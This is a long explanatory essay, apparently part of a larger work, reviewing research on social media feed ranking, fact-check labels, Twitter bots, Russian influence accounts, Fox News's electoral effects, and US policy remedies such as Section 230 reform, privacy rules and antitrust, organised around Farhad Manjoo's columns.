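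Participants' behavior also offset the change a little. They saw fewer posts from their own side but were more likely to like, share or comment on the ones they did see. Nyhan and colleagues also found that only about a fifth of American Facebook users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, and that news and politics each made up around 7 percent of the typical feed. Since most of the feed is family photographs and hobby groups, rearranging it might not be expected to change anyone's politics much.

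The most direct test of the worry about misinformation came out in July 2026. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut about 70 percent of posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation and found no measurable effects on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had been seeing many of these posts. The average user saw little from these sources because a small group saw most of it. A misinformation researcher, writing in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), called the study the most rigorous so far but warned that platforms may use it to clear themselves of blame.

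### The dispute over the emergency changes

During this period, Facebook made a series of temporary emergency changes to its usual ranking around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and co-authors published a letter in Science arguing that these changes had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which the experiment compared with the chronological one. A reader could therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from untrustworthy sources, when the experiment had partly measured an emergency version of it.

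Guess and co-authors replied that their paper had warned that a different version of the ranking might have given different results. That is fair, but the critics are right that the 69 percent figure can't be applied to an ordinary month. The finding about attitudes is more reliable, because the two feeds differed greatly, whatever the cause, and people's politics still stayed about the same.

### Two experiments on X

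Researchers have had more success moving opinions on X, formerly Twitter, and they did it without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they loaded. Their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, was published in Science in November 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, among them hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. A post with at least four counted as hostile. For one week during the 2024 campaign, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and inserted extra ones into other participants' feeds.

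The 1,256 participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. The estimates are rough, since the range for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and a survey the day after the experiment can't show whether the feeling lasted. Still, most participants hadn't noticed any change to their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers the researchers wanted.

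This worked when the bigger Facebook experiments did not because Piccardi and colleagues lowered only the posts most likely to make people angry. Lowering every post from like-minded sources also lowers things such as a cousin's holiday pictures. Participants' feeds on X were also far more political, with politics making up about a third of all posts. The hostile posts got no more likes and shares than other political posts, and lowering them had no detectable effect on how much people used X, so it is unclear whether a company would lose money by doing the same.

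*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand. Switching those users to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on their politics, just as on Facebook.

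Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched from it to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. Affective polarization and party loyalty stayed the same.

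Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did and 27 percent more from political activists, and it favoured conservative posts. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they later turned the ranking off. If this is right, the experiments that turned ranking off on Facebook came too late to undo its effects. But the two groups on X could also differ in some way the researchers didn't measure, because people have to choose the chronological feed deliberately. And a result from X under Elon Musk in 2023 may not apply to other networks.

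### One person's feed and everyone's

The objection to the deactivation experiment, that everyone around the participants carried on as before, applies to all of these experiments too. Suppose a person's hostility toward the other party depends on two things, their own feed and everyone else's:

hostility = a × (own feed is ranked) + b × (share of other people's feeds that are ranked)

An experiment on individuals changes the first term, a, but not the second, b. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, about half of the 23,377 participants had altered feeds, in a country with 231 million monthly users. That is about one user in 20,000, so the feeds of nearly all their friends stayed the same. If a is 0.2 and b is 2, such an experiment would measure an effect of 0.2, while introducing ranking for everyone would have an effect of 2.2. The experiment would also measure 0.2 if b were zero, so its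 result can't be used to estimate b.

There are good reasons to think b isn't zero, since people talk to friends who have read things on Facebook, and publishers and politicians write what they expect to rank well. In 2018 Facebook gave more weight to comments and reshares. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, European political parties complained that the change had pushed them toward more negative messages. A volunteer with a chronological feed in 2020 would still have read those messages or heard them on television.

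Nyhan and colleagues add that their design can't capture the effects of participants' earlier years on Facebook, although newer users responded no differently. These limits mean that the findings of no effect rule out much less than the headlines about them suggested, though they aren't evidence that ranking has changed society in the way Manjoo feared. An experiment that changed the feeds of whole towns for several years would be more informative, but nobody has run one.

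### Facebook's fact-check labels

Facebook's first large attempt to overrule its users' preferences began in December 2016. Users could report a story as false, and outside organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes would check it. If the fact-checkers disputed the story, Facebook attached a warning with a link to their explanation and moved the story down in News Feed, even for users who might have enjoyed it. Four months later, Manjoo called for a larger version of this approach.

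Manjoo was still uneasy about fact-checking. In Fresh Air's *How 5 Tech Giants Have Become More Like Governments Than Companies* (2017), they said it might help but could make Facebook "something like the ministry of information" in every country where it operated. The company would gain a new power by solving a problem it had caused. In *Facebook's Pandora's Box*, a column about Manjoo's article, Lashinsky (2017) predicted that hiring people to vet news would inevitably bring charges of political partisanship.

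Experiments since *True Enough* suggest that warning labels work even on people who strongly distrust fact-checkers, though less well. The book would lead one to expect the labels to fail with the people who most needed them, since partisans tend to see a neutral referee as biased. Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 of the experiments, with more than 14,000 participants, and reported in 2024 that labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28 percent overall and by about 13 percent among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. Facebook dropped its original "disputed" flag after a year, partly because it feared that the flag could entrench beliefs, and showed related articles from fact-checkers instead. It brought back more prominent labels in 2019.

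Lashinsky's prediction came true in January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced the end of the fact-checking programme in the United States and said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The programme stopped there that April. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, a system borrowed from X. Users write the corrections, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Unlike a fact-check, a note does not lower the post's place in the feed.

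## How false stories reach television, and which remedies Manjoo backed

A warning label on Facebook doesn't help when people hear a false story on television. A month after the magazine article on News Feed, Manjoo described how false stories reach television in *How Twitter is being gamed to feed misinformation* (2017). Twitter was much smaller than Facebook, but journalists used it heavily, so Manjoo thought it might influence the news even more than Facebook did.

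### From Twitter to cable news

A false story's route to television starts on a message board or in a Facebook group, where people agree on a message to push. They then use bots, which are cheap and easy to create, to post it on Twitter thousands of times with the same hashtag. Manjoo says the aim at this stage is to overwhelm Twitter rather than to persuade anyone, and that the biggest prize is a place on its list of trending topics. Journalists see the topic there and write about it, sometimes only to debunk it. Talk radio and prime-time cable shows then carry it to millions of people who may never have used Twitter.

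Twitter suited this purpose because users could stay anonymous, run many accounts at once and automate them. It also displayed every post's like and retweet counts, which people took as a sign of real popularity. In FuJo's *How Twitter Helps News Manipulators* (2017), a longer reprint of the column, the media researcher Alice Marwick says reporters also feel a responsibility to cover whatever is big on Twitter, even a conspiracy theory, because otherwise people may accuse them of bias.

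Manjoo's example is the rumour about Seth Rich, a young employee of the Democratic National Committee who was shot dead in Washington in July 2016. The police suspected a failed robbery, but conspiracy theorists claimed that Rich was killed for leaking the party's emails. American investigators concluded that Russian military intelligence had stolen them. In May 2017 the local Fox station reported that a private investigator had important new evidence. That night Manjoo watched hundreds of accounts with few or no followers tweet links to the report. By morning #SethRich was trending across the country, and the Fox News host Sean Hannity went on to become the theory's loudest promoter. The report was soon discredited, and Fox News retracted its own online article a week after publishing it.

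This example doesn't fit the route well, because television comes at the beginning as well as the end. People had been spreading the rumour online for months, but that night the bots were repeating a television report. *Epistemic Crisis* notes that a reporter for Fox News's own website "broke" the story nationally. Manjoo wondered whether Hannity would have picked up the rumour even without Twitter, but put the doubt aside after experts convinced them that bots might be "a growing and terrifying scourge on democracy". The doubt seems well founded, since Hannity could have learned of the story from his own network.

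Other stories took more complicated routes. Data & Society's *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online* (2017), which Marwick wrote with Rebecca Lewis, describes pro-Trump messages spreading through blogs, Facebook, YouTube, partisan news sites, bots and Trump's own Twitter account before influencing cable television and the big newspapers.

### How many bots there were

Manjoo's main evidence that bots were everywhere was an estimate that they had produced about a fifth of the Twitter discussion of the 2016 election. The estimate comes from *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, by Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara, who collected 20.7 million tweets in the weeks before the election. They ran the 50,000 most active accounts through BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, which scores each account from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles known bots. They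 counted the 7,183 accounts that scored above 0.5 as bots. Those accounts had posted nearly 19 percent of the tweets from the 50,000, and the researchers assumed that the proportion was the same among the other 2.7 million users.

The estimate depends on how accurately the program identifies bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify, such as those of members of parliament and self-declared bots. They then worked out how it would perform if 15 percent of Twitter accounts were bots and researchers used a stricter cutoff of 0.76. Out of 100,000 accounts, the program would flag about 3,000 bots and 2,100 people, and miss the other 12,000 bots. At the same error rate, it would flag about 2,500 of every 100,000 people on a network with no bots.

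This makes it very hard to estimate the number of bots by counting flagged accounts. To choose a sensible cutoff, researchers need to know roughly how common bots are, which is what they are trying to find out. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, call this circular reasoning. In April 2018 they found that Botometer, at the usual cutoff of 0.5, classified 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. They also manually inspected 230 flagged accounts from two larger samples, one of followers of German political parties and one of people who had tweeted about vaccines. Five used some harmless automation, such as a feed of science job openings, and none was a malicious bot. Many of the others belonged to doctors and researchers, or to people who had tweeted once and then lost interest.

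Gallwitz and Kreil go further, saying they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious bot that pretends to be human. Their samples can't show that such bots are rare, because they could inspect only accounts that still existed, and Twitter regularly removed bots. In 2018 Twitter reported finding about 50,000 automated accounts linked to Russia that had posted about the election. Still, nobody knows what share of the election talk came from bots, and Manjoo's "about a fifth" deserves little confidence.

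Manjoo also worried that people would start dismissing anyone they disliked as a bot. Work by Yan and co-authors, cited in *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication* (2024), suggests the worry was reasonable. People overestimate both how common bots are and how easily bots influence others.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) avoided having to detect foreign accounts themselves by using accounts that Twitter had already linked to foreign governments. Most belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans to spread disinformation. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and checked which tweets could have appeared in those users' feeds.

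In the last month of the campaign, the average participant could have seen about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians. That average overstates what most participants saw, because 1 percent of them accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway, saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats and independents did. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's opinions or votes. They didn't assign the posts at random, so they can't firmly rule out an effect, and they didn't study other platforms or the theft of the Democrats' emails.

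These results make it unlikely that Russian tweets persuaded many voters, but according to Manjoo, the manipulators are trying to reach journalists. There is direct evidence that they sometimes succeeded. Josephine Lukito and Chris Wells searched 33 major American news outlets and reported in 2018 that 32 had quoted tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts, usually as the opinions of ordinary Americans. The people running those accounts didn't have to make anything trend to get into the news.

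### Why Manjoo turned to Fox News

In May 2019 someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, to make her seem drunk. Facebook labelled the video as false and limited its spread but refused to delete it, which angered many commentators. In *Worry About Facebook. Rip Your Hair Out in Screaming Terror About Fox News*, Manjoo (2019) thought Facebook's response was reasonable. That same week Fox Business spliced together moments from a Pelosi news conference so that she seemed to stammer constantly, and Trump tweeted the Fox clip, not the slowed-down one. Fox did not apologise or take the clip down. Manjoo wrongly says that very few people saw the slowed-down video on Facebook; one copy had more than two million views within days.

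Manjoo argues more broadly that nearly every major political lie of the previous two decades depended on Fox News to reach the mainstream. Examples include the Swift Boat allegations against John Kerry, which also appear in *True Enough*, and the "death panels" that President Obama's health reform would supposedly create. Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president in 2008, introduced the phrase "death panels" in a Facebook post, so that example doesn't show that social networks were unimportant. It fits better with an argument Manjoo takes from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, that the most worrying lies come from politicians, presenters and other elites, who turn scattered rumours into full stories.

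By 2019, Manjoo had changed their mind about what mattered most. In November 2016 they had called fake news "just a symptom" of the power of social networks. Now they wrote that focusing on Facebook instead of Fox was to "mistake the symptom for the disease", which they identified as a right-wing propaganda network built over decades. They had seen the propaganda bots of 2017 as a terrifying danger, but now described digital fakery as a long-range threat. Other parts of the argument stayed the same. The Twitter column had already described cable television as the last stage in a false story's spread, with Hannity as the main example. Manjoo also still didn't want Facebook to decide what was true, and said that the last thing Mark Zuckerberg should have was more power over what people read.

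The best support for the 2019 column is *Network Propaganda* (Benkler, Faris and Roberts, 2018), which analyses four million news stories from April 2015 to January 2018. It compares two accusations from the spring of 2016, one against Bill Clinton and one against Trump, both connected to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Extreme partisan websites on each side pushed the accusation that suited them. Leading news organisations soon reported that an anti-Trump activist was behind the lawsuit against Trump, and that story faded. The story about Clinton began on Fox News's website, moved to the network's news and opinion programmes, and became Fox's most shared story on Facebook during the campaign.

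Benkler and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens to outlets that get facts wrong. Mainstream news organisations enjoy catching each other's mistakes, and their reporters can lose their jobs over false claims. Right-wing outlets rarely corrected one another, and their audiences tended to abandon any outlet that contradicted what they wanted to hear. *Epistemic Crisis* argues from this difference against blaming technology, since people on the left and right use the same social networks and would presumably be affected in the same way. But a technology could do more damage to an audience that already had a network like Fox, so the argument shows only that social networks are not enough on their own to explain the difference.

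Economists have also measured how Fox affects votes. Fox News is channel 25 on some cable systems and channel 65 on others, for reasons that have little to do with local politics, and people watch it more when the number is low. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used these differences to estimate that watching an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican share of the presidential vote among those viewers by 0.3 percentage points. They checked that Fox's cable channel number did not predict how counties had voted before the network existed. They also checked that it did not predict how much Fox was watched by local satellite subscribers, who have the same channel numbers nationwide.

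Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model to estimate how much lower the Republican share would have been without Fox:

| Election | Estimated loss without Fox News |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 points |
| 2004 | 3.59 points |
| 2008 | 6.34 points |

The last two figures are very large, and the 2004 estimate implies that Kerry would have won the popular vote. Both depend heavily on the model's assumptions about how people's views change over several years of watching. In the Benton Institute's *A New study shows that Fox News is more powerful*, Yurukoglu says that there is "a non-trivial amount of uncertainty" about them and that they were higher than he had expected. Even the smallest figure is several times the effect that Allcott and Gentzkow thought fake stories on Facebook might have had in 2016.

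David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested Fox's influence in an experiment published in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, they recruited roughly 800 regular Fox viewers in 2020 and paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. After four weeks, PolitiFact reports, those who switched believed less misinformation about Joe Biden. They were also about five percentage points more likely than the others to believe that people suffer from long Covid. They still liked Trump but had become a little more critical of him. The researchers still allowed participants to watch Fox, and according to Truth or Fiction some recorded it to watch later. When the payments stopped, most people went back to their old habits and the differences largely faded.

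The results show that committed partisans do learn from the other side's news, which is unexpected under the theory of selective perception in *True Enough*. They also suggest that Manjoo put too much emphasis on lies. Broockman and Kalla think much of Fox's influence came from what it left out, such as bad news about Trump's handling of the pandemic. Manjoo recommended a similar experiment in October 2019. Political Wire's *Fox News May Be Key to Trump's Fate* (2019) quotes Manjoo urging liberals to watch Fox because its reporters had begun to ask Trump harder questions while its opinion hosts defended him.

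Manjoo had no good idea of what to do about Fox, but an ordinary libel suit turned out to be one answer. After the 2020 election, Fox broadcast false claims that machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had rigged the vote, and in 2023 it paid the company $787.5 million to settle. Internal messages from the lawsuit showed people at Fox worrying that viewers would leave for more extreme channels if Fox contradicted the claims, much as Benkler and colleagues' account would predict. Dominion could sue because American law holds a broadcaster responsible for what it airs, but it could not have sued Facebook in the same way over users' posts making the same claims.

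### Section 230 and the Health Misinformation Act

The reason is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In July 2021 the Democratic senators Amy Klobuchar and Ben Ray Luján proposed an exception, the Health Misinformation Act. During a public health emergency, a company would lose its protection for health misinformation that its recommendation system promoted. The secretary of health and human services would define health misinformation.

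Manjoo opposed the bill in *Facebook is bad. Fixing it rashly could make it much worse*, an October 2021 New York Times column. The first objection was that nobody could be trusted with the secretary's job. Scientists had changed their minds repeatedly during the pandemic, and a future president might appoint someone hostile to science, who could even call discussions of abortion or birth control misinformation. That objection has looked more prescient since Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, became secretary in February 2025.

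Manjoo's second objection was that false statements about health are mostly legal in the United States, and the First Amendment prevents Congress from ordering companies to remove legal speech. Manjoo cites Daphne Keller of Stanford, who argues that Congress can't get around this by ordering companies not to recommend the speech, because courts examine a burden on speech as strictly as a ban. The third objection was that changing Section 230 could strengthen Facebook, which could afford to fight endless lawsuits, while smaller sites would have to delete anything risky. Facebook had told lawmakers that it welcomed changes to the law, but Etsy and Tripadvisor were nervous about them.

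An earlier exception supports the worry about smaller sites. After Congress in 2018 removed the protection for content that facilitated sex trafficking, Craigslist closed its entire American personals section rather than risk being sued. Congress could exempt small companies, though, as some other bills did.

Supporters of the Health Misinformation Act could reply that it was narrower than Manjoo made it sound. A site could still host any post, and could show posts in chronological order, without losing its protection. A site that did lose it wouldn't necessarily lose a lawsuit, because someone suing Facebook over a false post about vaccines would still need a legal ground, and usually there isn't one. The lack of legal grounds makes the bill both less dangerous and less useful, though sites would still have to pay to defend hopeless lawsuits.

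Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who was working with the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, gave Manjoo a stronger reply, suggesting that Congress could limit how many times people can reshare a post, whatever it says. Nobody would have to decide what was true, and Lessig thought such a rule might survive in court. It would also slow accurate news, the same drawback that removing reshared posts had in the 2020 Facebook experiment.

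The Health Misinformation Act never came to a vote. Section 230's main protection was still in place when the law turned 30 in February 2026, despite a bipartisan Senate bill to repeal it. Courts have changed the law's effect more than Congress has. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a company's choices about what to include in a feed, which supports Manjoo and Keller's position. But the majority did not decide whether this covers a feed based only on users' behaviour, not the company's judgment about content, which is close to how Manjoo described News Feed in 2017.

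A federal appeals court soon used the ruling against the companies. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, it reasoned that if recommendations are a company's own speech, Section 230 doesn't protect them, because the law covers only what other people say. Other plaintiffs have avoided the question of content by suing over the apps' design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Cases like this may be a more effective way to hold the companies responsible than the bills Manjoo opposed, but they concern injuries to particular users, and a false story about an election rarely injures anyone in a way a court can measure.

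### Privacy, research data and antitrust

A week later, in *But what should we actually do about Facebook?*, Manjoo (2021) compared six remedies that experts had suggested. Manjoo called rules about speech the "least palatable" and favoured strong rules on privacy and transparency.

The privacy rules would limit the personal information companies could collect and use for advertising, and Congress could create an agency to enforce them. Manjoo thought the rules would hurt Facebook's main business without making the government judge anyone's opinions. But they might do little about misinformation, because News Feed relies mostly on what people do on Facebook itself, and Hannity and the bots in the Twitter column did not depend on browsing histories.

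A partial test came in 2021, when Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites. Meta said the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, but by 2024 its revenue was nearly 40 percent higher than in 2021. That growth also counts against another of the six suggestions, by Robby Soave of the magazine Reason, who thought the best remedy was to do nothing and wait for Facebook to collapse. Manjoo feared that Congress would not pass a general privacy law, and it still has not.

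The case for transparency is stronger. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, had drafted a bill that would force large platforms to give outside researchers data on what users see and how they respond. Manjoo found it hard to think of many downsides, but an obvious one is that transparency can conflict with privacy. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, got its data on tens of millions of Facebook users from an academic's app. Persily's answer was to vet the researchers and control how they handled the data. The 2020 election experiments show the need for such a law, because they were possible only with Meta's agreement to take part.

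In the United States, researchers have less access now than when Manjoo wrote. Senators introduced a bill similar to what Persily had proposed in December 2021, but Congress never passed it. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to track popular posts, and replaced it with one that had stricter eligibility rules. In the European Union, by contrast, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms since October 2025 to study risks to the EU, including to its elections. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

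Manjoo was more doubtful about breaking up Facebook. Matt Stoller, an anti-monopoly campaigner, told Manjoo that separate companies would compete to be safer, but that a breakup wouldn't be enough by itself. In June 2021 Judge James Boasberg had dismissed two antitrust cases against the company. He ruled that the states had waited too long to challenge its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and that the Federal Trade Commission had not adequately supported its claim that Facebook had a monopoly. The commission filed a better complaint, and the case went to trial in 2025.

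Boasberg ruled for Meta that November. He found that people now used Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos from strangers, and that Meta therefore had to compete with TikTok and YouTube. Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time on posts from friends. The commission appealed in January 2026. Even if it wins, a separate Instagram would still have an incentive to rank posts by what keeps people watching.
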